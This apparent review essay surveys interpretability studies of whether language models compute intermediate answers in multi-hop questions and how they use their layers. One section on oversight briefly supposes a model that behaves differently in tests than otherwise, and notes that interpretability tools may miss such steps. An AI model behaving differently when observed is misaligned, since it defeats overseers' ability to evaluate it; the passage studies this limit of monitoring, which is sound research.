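A model can answer two questions correctly on their own and still fail the question that combines them. Biran and colleagues suspected that the model sometimes computes the intermediate answer too late. Suppose that only layers 5 to 15 can retrieve whom John Lennon married, but the model doesn't identify Lennon until layer 18. By then, the layers that could retrieve his spouse have already run. The researchers tested this explanation with a method called back-patching.

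1. Run the model on the question and save the hidden state at one position after a higher layer, say layer 18.
2. Run the model on the same question again. At the same position, replace the hidden state after a lower layer, say layer 4, with the saved one.
3. Let the run continue from layer 5 upward and record the answer.

The second run only passes the saved state through layers 5 to 18 again, with the same weights and no new facts. If the model now answers correctly, those layers were able to do the missing computation once they had the right input.

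Back-patching produced the right answer for 32 to 66 per cent of the questions that the models had got wrong. This fits the idea that the first step sometimes finishes too late, but a question counted as solved if any combination of source and target layer worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such combinations for each position. With so many attempts, some might produce the right answer by luck, and we can't tell how many from the success rate alone. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't yet a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

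Their direct evidence that the intermediate answer appears later in failed cases than in successful ones is mixed. It did so in four of the six models, but appeared slightly earlier in the other two. *Back Attention* (2025) traces many failures to a later stage, when the model extracts the requested attribute and competing candidates disrupt the prediction. Its proposed remedy, like back-patching, gives lower layers access to information from higher ones. Both remedies could help even if models fail for several reasons.

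### A model that learned to take two steps

Researchers rarely know which combinations of facts appeared in an existing language model's training data. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, avoided this problem by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. The training data contained single facts, equivalent to "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and some of their combinations, equivalent to "Barack's wife was born in 1964". They then tested whether the model could complete combinations it had never seen.

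After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly but got no more than 9.2 per cent of the new combinations right. Wang and colleagues kept training it for about 50 times as long, and its accuracy on new combinations rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

In the trained model, the layers up to layer 5 retrieved the equivalent of "Michelle", and the layers above used it to retrieve "1964". Activation patching confirmed that the final answer depended on the state at layer 5. When grokking began, the logit lens already gave the intermediate answer a high rank at that layer, but the final answer depended only very weakly on the state there. Wang and colleagues infer that the model had at first memorised a direct mapping from each question to its answer.

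They explain the switch by how much each route has to store. The version of the model they analysed was trained on nine combined facts for each single fact. Memorising everything takes ten entries per single fact, one for the fact itself and nine for the combinations. The two-step route needs at most two, one copy in the lower layers and one in the upper layers. Training that penalises large weights favours the route that stores less in the long run.

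The need for two copies also explains why the model didn't learn to combine certain facts with one another, even after two million training steps. These facts appeared in training only on their own, so nothing had led the model to store them in the upper layers. Facts stored in lower layers don't help with a step that takes place higher up, a limitation that back-patching tries to get around in large models.

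The experiment shows that a transformer can learn ordered steps, but not that success on new combinations always requires them. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that reuse the same weights at several depths. It found that a model can grok without reasoning through a two-step circuit, and can have such a circuit without grokking.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known example in a commercial model is in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), where Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They approximated the model's computation with a network of features, each tending to correspond to a recognisable concept, and mapped which features influenced which others.

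One path in the model led from Dallas to Texas, and Texas combined with the request for a capital to produce Austin. To check that the model used this path, researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

But they also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The two routes ran in parallel in the same forward pass, so asking which one a model takes on a given question can be misleading. It may be better to ask how much each route contributes, which could vary by question.

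### Tasks with no visible intermediate answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick made the clearest case that models sometimes compute an intermediate answer first and sometimes don't. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 had to give a word's opposite in Spanish, the English opposite became readable before the Spanish translation. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, such as 1942 for Martin Scorsese, who directed "Cape Fear", the average over correctly answered questions showed no sign of the director before the year.

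Each example's score was the best reciprocal rank that an intermediate answer reached in any layer. Some tasks have two possible intermediate answers, and either counted. For example, to add 10 to 699 and double the result, a model could first compute 709 (699 plus 10) or 1,398 (699 doubled).

Across all correctly answered examples, 82 per cent scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. For four other models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, the share was 77 to 85 per cent. Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that in most examples the model clearly either computes an intermediate answer or goes directly to the final one.

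The scale exaggerates this split. A score of at least 0.5 means the intermediate answer ranked first or second, and a score below 0.1 means it ranked lower than tenth, so only ranks three to ten fall in between. The model's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so a director's name could rank 50th, far above chance, and still count as absent. The difference between the Spanish task and the film task is real, but the 82 per cent figure doesn't prove that the model uses two sharply separate mechanisms.

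An intervention gives some support to the distinction. Khandelwal and Pavlick took a hidden state from a run where the model was translating the opposite of one word into German, and inserted it into a run where the model was translating the opposite of another word into Spanish. If the state holds an opposite that later layers use, the second run should give the Spanish translation of the first word's opposite. The score for that answer rose by 0.20 on average, and the score for the original answer fell by 0.95. So the later layers made some use of the inserted opposite, though the insertion weakened the original answer more than it strengthened the new one. The score for the German translation of the first word's opposite also rose, by 0.24, which suggests that the state carried the target language or a finished answer as well.

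This experiment measured the effect on the model's final output, which the experiment on months in Llama-3.1-8B did not. The effects were smaller for other tasks. When the researchers transplanted a state from "add 10 and double" into "add 100 and double", the model's output mainly moved towards the final answer to the first problem, which is not evidence that the model used an intermediate sum.

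### What predicts the route

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for an explanation in the vectors that the model has for tokens before the first layer and after the last. A task counts as a translation, in the geometric sense, if adding one fixed vector v to the initial vector of any input gives roughly the output vector of its answer:

initial vector of x + v ≈ output vector of the answer

They fitted v on 100 examples of each task and measured how well it worked on the rest. The better the fit, the less the model showed an intermediate answer. The fit explained 65 per cent of the variation between tasks (r² = 0.65), and the average across the models tested was about the same. They suggest that a model treats a familiar combination as a single relation if training has given that combination a simple geometric form, and otherwise works through the steps.

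The correlation rests on 12 tasks, because the model answered too few examples correctly in the other six. It also fell to 0.30 when a version of Patchscopes replaced the logit lens. A good fit doesn't mean that the vector finds the right answer, either. Fit is measured by the angle between vectors, so if the output vectors for years all point in similar directions, one fixed vector could land near all of them without picking out 1942. The geometry is therefore a useful predictor of when the intermediate answer will be missing, but we don't yet know whether it's the reason.

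Accuracy was only weakly related to the route (r² = 0.22). Models often answered correctly with no visible intermediate answer, and often answered wrongly despite a clear one. When all the tasks were pooled, the intermediate answer looked much clearer in successful cases than in failed ones. After looking at the tasks separately, Khandelwal and Pavlick concluded that most of this difference probably came from the uneven mix of tasks.

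### Knowing both facts is not enough

The compositionality gap is the percentage of combined questions a model gets wrong, among those whose steps it can answer separately. Suppose a model can name the directors of 100 films and give each director's birth year, but when asked directly for the birth year of a film's director, it is right for only 60 of the films. The gap is then 40 per cent.

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured it on four tasks, with 100 examples of each. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

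| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 18% |

Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters did no better than the version with 70 billion. Models that could write out their reasoning before answering had smaller gaps than comparable models that answered immediately, although OpenAI publishes too little about o4-mini to show why it improved so much.

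A large gap suggests that models don't have a general procedure for combining the facts they can recall. If they did, a model that could recall both facts would usually be able to combine them. But the gap doesn't show which route a model used when it failed. It could have found the intermediate answer too late, or it could have relied on a direct association that it never learned properly.

### Why other studies found a more consistent order

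The 15-task benchmark and Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests both used the logit lens on small open models, but only the benchmark results showed a consistent order. The choice of tasks explains much of the difference. Every benchmark task involves changing the form or language of a word or picking an item from a list. None requires recalling two facts about the world in sequence, as the film task does, so the benchmark contains few combinations that a model is likely to have learned as a single association.

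The benchmark's curves are averages, which can hide differences between tasks and between examples. Khandelwal and Pavlick's average over all tasks shows a clear peak for the intermediate answer, although the film task shows none. In the "add 100 and double" task, examples were spread fairly evenly along the scale, which a single average curve would have hidden.

Prompt wording can't explain the difference from the benchmark, since both studies mostly gave examples without instructions, but it may explain part of the difference from the earlier two-hop studies. A prompt such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" names both steps, and "the performer of Imagine" gives the model a natural place to identify John Lennon. Khandelwal and Pavlick left such wording out, thinking it would favour the two-step route. When they added instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the compositionality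 gap shrank faster as models grew. That experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the models also changed their route.

### Questions without shortcuts

A model can sometimes answer a two-hop question without finding the intermediate answer, because the subject and the final answer often appear together in its training data. Suppose a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It should first find the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But it could guess the United States without finding the year, since many documents mention Johansson and the United States together, and the United States is a good guess for any question about a country.

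Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test that excludes questions a model could answer by a shortcut. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so these documents served as a substitute for it. They also removed questions that a model could still answer when the subject's name was deleted. In an earlier dataset about celebrities, the subject and answer appeared together in at least one document for 85 per cent of the questions.

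On questions where the model could recall both facts, GPT-4o answered 84.5 per cent correctly when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5.7 per cent when it was a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6 and 6.7 per cent. Over the whole test, GPT-4o got 7.6 per cent right without writing any steps and 92.8 per cent when it could write them out. The 7.6 per cent score is low partly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions involve a year and only 166 involve a country. The models scored about three times as high when the researchers left out their precautions against shortcuts.

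This undermines the idea that correct answers to ordinary two-hop questions prove two-step reasoning. It also shows that models can combine some facts they have never seen together. Tests on OLMo 7B, an open model whose training data anyone can search, confirmed this for a handful of questions. In 12 of the 13 cases where the model succeeded at some point in training, it learned to answer the two single questions before the combined one.

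The test also helps explain why Khandelwal and Pavlick found such a weak link between accuracy and visible intermediate answers. Yang, Kassner and colleagues used Patchscopes on Mistral 7B and could read the intermediate answer more often in the country questions, which models tend to get right, than in the year questions, which they mostly get wrong. When shortcuts are available, a model can succeed without the intermediate answer, which weakens the link. When shortcuts are removed, success may depend more on the intermediate answer. This explanation is tentative because it rests on a comparison between only two kinds of question in one model.

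### Several candidates at once

Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, argue that a model answering a two-step question often carries many candidate intermediate answers forward together, rather than just one. For example, when asked for the first letter of a banana's colour, a model might activate "yellow" strongly and "brown" and "green" more weakly, then activate "y", "b" and "g" in similar proportions.

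They tested this on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with questions such as what the telephone calling code is for a celebrity's country of birth. At each layer, they used the logit lens to score 117 countries, then fitted a linear formula to predict the model's final score for each possible answer from those 117 scores. From about two thirds of the way through the layers, the formula explained on average more than half of the variation in the final scores. In the middle layers, the country scores predicted the final answers better than the answers' own scores did.

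If a model works this way, its answer may not follow from its top candidate. In an invented example, the middle layers give "yellow" a score of 4, "brown" 3 and "blue" 3, and later layers add up the scores of colours that share a first letter. The letter "y" gets 4 and "b" gets 6, so the model answers "b". Someone who read only the top candidate, "yellow", could not explain that answer.

Shalev and colleagues did not test whether changing the country scores changes the final answer. A celebrity's name could activate both "France" and the French calling code by separate direct routes, and the linear formula would fit just as well. They argue that this is less plausible when a whole list of candidates and their matching answers appear in the same order. But their questions come from the celebrity dataset in which 85 per cent were open to shortcuts, so direct associations remain a serious alternative.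 They also report the same pattern when models make up answers about people who don't exist, for whom there should be no memorised associations. This is stronger evidence, although a name can still suggest a nationality.

### Final answers that appear first

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, extended the search to questions with three and four hops. They used Patchscopes on GPT-J and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and analysed questions where the model got both the whole chain and each individual fact right.

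For two-hop questions in Llama 3, the intermediate answer was first readable at the subject at layer 4.6 on average, before the final answer became readable at the last word at layer 10.1. For four-hop questions, the order was reversed, with the final answer appearing at layer 4.2 and the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6. A model that computes each step from the previous result can't have the final answer before the first intermediate one.

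Liu and colleagues propose that models recall facts in parallel at different positions. By the last word, the prompt contains many clues to the final answer, and early layers may already associate them with it. Higher layers then select from what the model has recalled. On this account, an apparent two-step circuit is just the most likely pattern of recall, and back-patching works because the lower layers run again and can recall the missing fact.

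Their results differ between the two models, however. For four-hop questions in GPT-J, the first intermediate answer emerged at layer 5.4 on average and the final answer at layer 9.5, so the inversion doesn't appear in that comparison, though only 42 questions qualified for it. Patchscopes output is also noisy at early layers, where the model may produce a common name by accident. Liu and colleagues filtered the output in two ways and still found the inversion in Llama 3.

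To test whether the early signal matters, they also replaced hidden states with ones from a run in which they had added noise to the subject. In GPT-J, disturbing early layers at the last few words reduced the probability of the right answer more than disturbing the subject did. In Llama 3, disturbing the last words had a much weaker effect than disturbing the subject. So Llama 3, which shows the clearest inversion, seems to depend less on the early answer than GPT-J does. The inversion is good evidence against a strict order in what becomes readable, but weaker evidence that the early answer determines the output.

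### When an overseer finds no intermediate answer

If an overseer looks for an intermediate answer and finds none, the model may still have computed one. The answer may have been at another position, just as "John Lennon" appears at "Imagine" rather than at the end of the prompt. It may also have been in a form that the logit lens can't decode, or spread over several candidates. Biran and colleagues failed to find the intermediate answer at the subject in 25 to 54 per cent of the questions their models answered correctly.

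When a tool finds no intermediate answer, the model may still have computed one. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model computes an intermediate answer first in 80 of 100 cases and answers directly in the other 20. A tool that detects 60 per cent of the intermediate answers and never gives a false alarm would find 48 of them and miss 32. It would therefore find nothing in 52 cases, and in most of those, 32, the model had computed an intermediate answer.

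A better tool would find the intermediate answer in some of the 32 missed cases, but not in the 20 direct ones, where the model doesn't compute one. Similarly, a model that has learned to connect a certain style of prompt with cautious behaviour might behave cautiously in a test without representing "this is a test" as a separate step. An overseer could not tell from the lack of a readable step whether the model behaves differently in tests, and would have to compare its behaviour across prompts instead.

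Finding an intermediate answer is evidence that the model uses it, but not proof. Wang and colleagues could read one before their model relied on it, and Biran and colleagues found an intermediate answer in 41 to 78 per cent of the questions that their models got wrong. Blocking the intermediate answer also may not stop the model from reaching the final one. In the Dallas example, an overseer who blocked Texas would have left the direct path to Austin in place.

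## Do models use later layers for later or harder steps?

If layers carry out subtasks in order, each step that depends on an earlier one has to happen at a higher layer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) derives two predictions from this: problems with more steps should use more layers, and the later steps of any one problem should take place in later layers. The paper's experiments supported neither prediction in existing language models, although a 2026 study of family relations found limited support for the first.

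A model could also solve longer problems without using later layers, either by beginning the first step at a lower layer or by combining steps in pairs. Suppose it has to work out how two people are related from a chain of eight relations ("the son of the brother of the wife of ..."). Adding one relation at a time takes seven steps in sequence. Combining neighbouring relations in pairs, then the four results in pairs, then the last two, takes only three. So if depth doesn't grow with the number of steps, that is evidence against a model that adds one step at a time, but not against every kind of ordered computation.

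### Deleting and swapping layers

Changing the order of a model's layers often does surprisingly little damage. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, by removing one layer or swapping two neighbouring layers without retraining. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy in predicting the next token, except when the first layer was removed or moved, which ruined the predictions of every model. Swapping the last two layers did the same in some models. In the middle, swapping two layers did less harm than removing one.

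Belrose and colleagues had already found in 2023 that deleting any single layer except the first made a model's predictions only very slightly worse.

If layer 16 needed a result from layer 15, swapping the two would make layer 16 run without it. The experiment therefore suggests that neighbouring layers rarely depend closely on each other when a model processes ordinary text. But most words in ordinary text don't require a series of dependent steps. Dependent steps could also be several layers apart, in which case swapping neighbours would leave their order intact. In the experiment on months, for example, removing a result at layer 15 changed what appeared around layer 18.

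Csordás and colleagues note that mathematics is the notable exception in studies of this kind. In one study they cite, researchers removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its MMLU score, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but the removal harmed its performance in mathematics. We would expect this if mathematics depends more on results passed from layer to layer, so Csordás and colleagues concentrated on mathematical problems.

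### Four stages of inference

Lad and colleagues propose that models process text in four stages, and they looked for signs of these in 16 models from five families.

1. **Detokenization.** The first layers assemble tokens into words and names. Their attention heads concentrate on nearby tokens, and one head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B links the pieces of long words such as "refurbishments".
2. **Feature engineering.** The next layers build up the meaning of words in context. A probe that tests whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences works best in the middle layers, where the logit lens still spreads its probability over many tokens.
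3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about the midpoint, groups of neurons that each raise the scores of certain tokens jointly narrow down the next word. These neurons are most common at about 85 per cent of the model's depth.
4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, neurons that lower the scores of certain tokens become more common than those that raise them, and the prediction takes its final form.

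These stages describe how layers differ in general function, averaged over a million tokens of text, not the steps a model takes on a particular problem. To get from the title "Imagine" to John Lennon's spouse, a model may have to retrieve two facts, and both retrievals could happen in the feature engineering stage. We can't tell from the stages which retrieval comes first, or whether the second uses the result of the first.

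### Skipping a layer in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues tested more directly whether later layers use the results of earlier ones. Most of their analyses use the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

1. Run the model on a problem and record what each layer adds to the residual stream.
2. Run it again on the same problem, but skip one layer by passing its input unchanged to the next.
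3. Compare what each later layer adds in the two runs.

The score for a later layer is

change = length of (new contribution − old contribution) / length of old contribution

Suppose layer 50 normally adds (3, 4), a vector of length 5. When the model skips layer 20, layer 50 adds (3, 1) instead. The difference between the two vectors has length 3, which is divided by the original length to give a score of 3/5 = 0.6. A score of 0 would mean that layer 50 didn't depend on layer 20. The researchers took the highest score over all positions and problems, so that a dependence the model rarely uses would still show up.

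Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the contributions of later layers much more than skipping one in the second half did. But layers in the second half were just as important for predicting the current token. Csordás and colleagues infer that these layers adjust the prediction mostly independently of one another.

In a second version of the test, the researchers skipped the layer only up to a certain position and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect there, except for a few layers at the very top. The upper half's computation at one word is therefore mostly of no use at the words that follow. This fits Biran and colleagues' finding on two-hop questions, where the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 identified John Lennon at the word "Imagine" well within the lower half of its layers.

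Two simpler measurements change at about the same depth. The size of each layer's contribution relative to the hidden state drops sharply around the middle of the model and rises again only in the last few layers. Some decline is expected because the hidden state grows as the layers add to it, but that growth explains a gradual decline better than a sudden drop. The direction of the contributions also changes. For much of the first half of the model, they tend to point against the hidden state, which suggests that the layers are removing information, while in the second half they tend to reinforce it.

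Ten problems are a small sample, but the results were similar in the Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 405 billion parameters and, less strongly, in two Qwen 3 models. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, however, the lower layers seemed to collect information without building on one another, and the model began to combine information from earlier positions only at around layer 40. The boundary therefore isn't at the midpoint in every model. The researchers also found individual pairs of layers, some of them far apart, in which the later layer built directly on the earlier one. These results are compatible with short sequences of steps, mainly in the lower half of most models.

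### More hops and harder problems

To test whether longer problems reach deeper, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, which averages the layer numbers and gives more weight to layers with larger effects:

d = Σ (l × e_l) / Σ e_l

Here e_l is how much skipping layer l affects later positions. If a tiny model's four layers have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is (1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1) / 10 = 2. If a harder problem reversed the effects to 1, 2, 3 and 4, the score would rise to 3.

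The score didn't rise with the number of hops in MQuAKE questions or with the difficulty level of MATH problems. The test used 20 examples for each number of hops and each difficulty level.

Another test, on individual problems, replaced the hidden state of one token at one layer with an uninformative average. If this changes the answer, the model still needed information from that token at that depth. A model that works out 3 + 5 − 2 + 4 from left to right should finish with the 3 in early layers and still need the 4 in later ones. In the arithmetic examples, however, all the tokens remained equally important until about the middle of the model. The results for two-hop questions were less clear.

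Csordás and colleagues conclude that models process everything with a fixed circuit rather than breaking a problem into subproblems and combining the results. The depth score can't support such a strong conclusion because it counts only effects on later positions, so it would miss a late step that completes the answer at the current position. The replacement experiment doesn't have this weakness, but it covers few examples.

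Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to 12 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They compared three sets of tasks: HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text; GSM8K; and AIME24, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. They used one measure to find the layer at which contributions switch, on average, from removing information to reinforcing it. They report that this "effective depth" stays at a similar fraction of the total number of layers as models grow and is largely the same across tasks.

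Their detailed figures show a slight increase on this measure. Seven of the 12 models had a greater effective depth on AIME24 than on HellaSwag, and the other five had the same depth on both. But these tasks differ in subject as well as difficulty. From GSM8K to AIME24, which are both mathematical, effective depth rose in three models, fell in four and stayed the same in five, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the increase. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one small model, a measure based on the logit lens put the effective depth at layer 20 for HellaSwag, layer 1 for GSM8K and layer 24 for AIME24.

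Models may use the same depth for later or harder steps because of how they are usually trained. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, later steps used more layers, especially in models trained to predict only the answers and not the questions. They judged this by eye from four examples. Training an existing Llama model further on the same arithmetic made little difference on individual problems, even though the average measure of depth rose.

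### Why deeper models still do better

Models with more layers generally perform better. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 models and found that depth predicted performance even after they controlled for layer width. If the extra layers don't carry out extra steps, they must help in some other way.

Csordás and colleagues compared a Qwen 2.5 model of 28 layers with one of 48. For each of the 1,344 ways to pair a layer from one model with a layer from the other, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's hidden states from the smaller model's. If the larger model did something new in its additional layers, the smaller model's states should predict those layers badly. Instead, the maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of 28 would correspond roughly to layer 24 of 48. They describe the larger model as a stretched-out version of the smaller one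 that does the same kind of work in smaller steps.

This is suggestive evidence from a single pair of models. Both models read the same tokens and predict the next word, so their hidden states should have much in common near the first and last layers. The maps' error is also averaged over the whole hidden state, so it might hardly change if a few layers of the larger model computed an additional intermediate answer that took up only a small part of that state.

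*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) compares several explanations of why depth helps. One, which it calls compositional assembly, is that layers build complex features out of simpler ones. Another, ensemble averaging, is that many similar layers reduce error, much as averaging many noisy measurements does. A third is that each layer makes a small correction along a continuous path. The paper finds that the part of a model's prediction error that depends on depth is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so doubling the layers would roughly halve it. Ensemble averaging and the third explanation both predict a smooth decline of this general kind, and neither requires a model to use additional layers for additional steps.

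### Early guesses and later revisions

Predictions for some tokens settle in later layers than others. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues used the tuned lens to follow predictions through four models with up to 8 billion parameters. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common tokens in over 75 per cent of cases. Only about a third of final predictions were among those ten, and later layers replaced almost 80 per cent of the early predictions. The researchers call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

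Calling the early prediction a "guess" may overstate what the model is doing. When a hidden state contains little information about the context, the tuned lens can match the final prediction best by favouring common words, so it would show "the" even if the model didn't use that prediction. The researchers retrained the lens with the influence of "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" still ranked first very often in early layers. This makes a simple bias in the lens a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that later layers use the early prediction as input.

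The layer at which the model's eventual output token first became its top prediction also varied with the kind of word. This happened at around layer 5 for words such as "the", and close to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. When a fact took three tokens to write, as "New York City" does, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27 in Pythia-6.9B, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Once the model has written "New York", "City" is easy to predict.

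Harder tokens seem to need more layers, but the model may not be taking more steps to reach them. The prediction of a noun could settle late because several nouns have similar scores. Common words can also appear to settle early, since a lens that shows "the" in most early layers will match the final prediction early whenever that prediction is "the".

Gupta and colleagues found a different kind of order in multiple-choice questions, where the permitted answers (A, B, C and D) rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the layers and the model settled on one of them in the second half. To test this without the lens, they took the hidden state from a prompt that asked whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in the early layers, but in later layers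 it answered "positive" or "negative", although neither was an option in the question.

The hidden state therefore fixes the kind of answer by a certain depth, but the experiment doesn't show that the model chooses among the options afterwards. The inserted state might contain both options, leaving the choice to later layers, or it might already contain the answer "positive". The researchers counted either option as the same outcome, so their results fit both possibilities. In Llama 3 8B, the lens also failed to predict where the switch would happen, because the middle layers ranked "neutral" near the top although it wasn't an option.

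### Chains of family relations

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) varied the number of steps in a task while keeping the answer to a single token, so the model couldn't write out any steps. For example, a two-hop story states that Michael has a son called John and that John has a sister called Elizabeth, then ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", which the model should continue with "daughter". The longest stories in the main tests had ten hops.

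The models tested came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families and had up to 14 billion parameters. In most of the smaller models, accuracy was poor and began to rise at the same layer for short and long chains. In some larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer began to appear in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. We would expect this if longer chains need more layers.

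The researchers also used activation patching to find when information moves. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", then restored the original hidden state at one position and layer. If restoring it at the changed word brings back the original answer, later layers can still take the information from there. If restoring it at the last word brings back the original answer, the information has already reached the last word.

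In longer stories, information left the changed word at a lower layer. On average, it also reached the last word at a lower layer, but not in another set of stories with more varied relations. The models seem to handle longer chains partly by starting at a lower layer. The order in which they brought in the relations was mostly inconsistent, except that most models brought in the last relation last.

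Curth and colleagues describe this as limited evidence that pretrained models adapt their use of depth to the task, which seems right. The patching tests used at most 30 stories for each combination of model and chain length, including stories that the model got wrong. Longer chains also make the stories longer, so information may move earlier because of the extra text rather than the longer chain. Adding sentences irrelevant to the answer would help distinguish the two explanations, but the stories contained none.

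The effect became clearer when the researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories. They compared full finetuning, which changes all the weights, with LoRA, which makes smaller adjustments, here only to the attention blocks. With either method, the models began combining information in earlier layers and finished in later ones when the chains were longer. Only the fully finetuned models also needed more layers before the right answer became readable.

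The fully finetuned models lost their general ability to produce language, and they did worse on chains of 11 to 15 hops, which the LoRA models could handle. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to use all its layers for ten hops has none left for an eleventh. After training, the relations in the story reached the fully finetuned models' final prediction in a clear order, from the last in the text to the first.

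### Why the studies disagree

Curth and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Hu and colleagues partly to averaging. Hu and colleagues, like Csordás and colleagues, measured depth over many tokens of an answer, most of which may be easy even when the problem is hard. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and an extra hop delays one of them from layer 20 to layer 26. The average rises by only 6/20 = 0.3 layers, which a small experiment would probably miss. If the answer were a single token, the same delay would raise the average by the full six layers.

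The studies also measure different things. Hu and colleagues' main measure, like several of Csordás and colleagues', tracks how much each layer changes the hidden state as a whole, or in which direction. The change from "slow" to "Slow" could be a small part of that. If a hidden state has a length of 50 and a layer adds a vector of length 2, the layer changes the state by only 4 per cent of its length, but this may be enough to change the answer. The logit lens would then show the new answer, while a measure of total change would make the layer look unimportant. A layer could also alter the hidden state a great deal without affecting which token ranks highest.

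Starting at an earlier layer on longer chains wouldn't raise a model's depth score either. The score rises only when later layers become relatively more important, so it could stay the same or fall as the model uses its lower layers more. To that extent, the results of Csordás and colleagues are compatible with those of Curth and colleagues.

Averaging can't explain everything, though, because Csordás and colleagues still found no delay for later steps when they replaced hidden states in individual arithmetic problems and recorded the largest effect on any answer token. Family relations and arithmetic may work differently. The clearest results in pretrained models come from one artificial task, so we don't know how often models adapt their depth in ordinary use.

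### Depth in reasoning models

Reasoning models do much better on hard problems, possibly because they do more within each forward pass. Hu and colleagues tested this explanation with Qwen models further trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The table gives the layer at which each model's contributions change from removing information to reinforcing it.

| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
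|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 16 | 11 | 16 |
| Its reasoning version | 28 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Its reasoning version | 48 | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| Its reasoning version | 64 | 42 | 42 | 46 |

Apart from one low value for the 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning versions go no deeper than the originals. Hu and colleagues conclude that the improvement probably comes from reasoning over a longer text rather than from more computation per token. If this also holds for the largest reasoning models, which they didn't test, the extra steps are in the text, where an overseer can at least look for them.

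A few tokens could still need unusually many layers without changing these averages much. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) proposes a way to count them. For each token, it finds the layer at which the prediction settles, meaning that the model's intermediate prediction is close to the final one from that layer on. If that layer is in the last part of the model, the paper classifies the token as "deep-thinking". The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a text. For example, in a 40-layer model with the boundary at layer 32, if 30 of a text's 200 tokens settle at layer 32 or later, the ratio is 0.15.

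The ratio avoids the problem of averaging layer numbers, but late settling doesn't always mean more reasoning. Two words that fit almost equally well could keep changing places until the last layers. Gupta and colleagues found that nouns and verbs settle later than words such as "the", so a text with more nouns and verbs might have a higher ratio even if its subject is no harder.

*The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that split hidden states into separate features, to compare responses in which models reason at length with responses in which they don't. Features associated with reasoning were easiest to tell apart in the last part of the network. At layer 20, the tokens that stood out mostly concerned the topic, while at layer 30 they were mostly words that organise the argument. The paper takes this as a sign that later layers increasingly control the course of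 the reasoning. But the last layers also prepare the next token, and long reasoning contains more linking words, so the same pattern could appear without any additional steps in those layers.

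## How far can the methods show what a layer does?

Researchers find out what a layer does by reading hidden states, or by changing them and recording what happens to the output. A reading can miss an answer that later layers use, or show one that they don't use. An intervention can make an important layer look useless, because other layers may make up for its loss.

### The dispute over lenses

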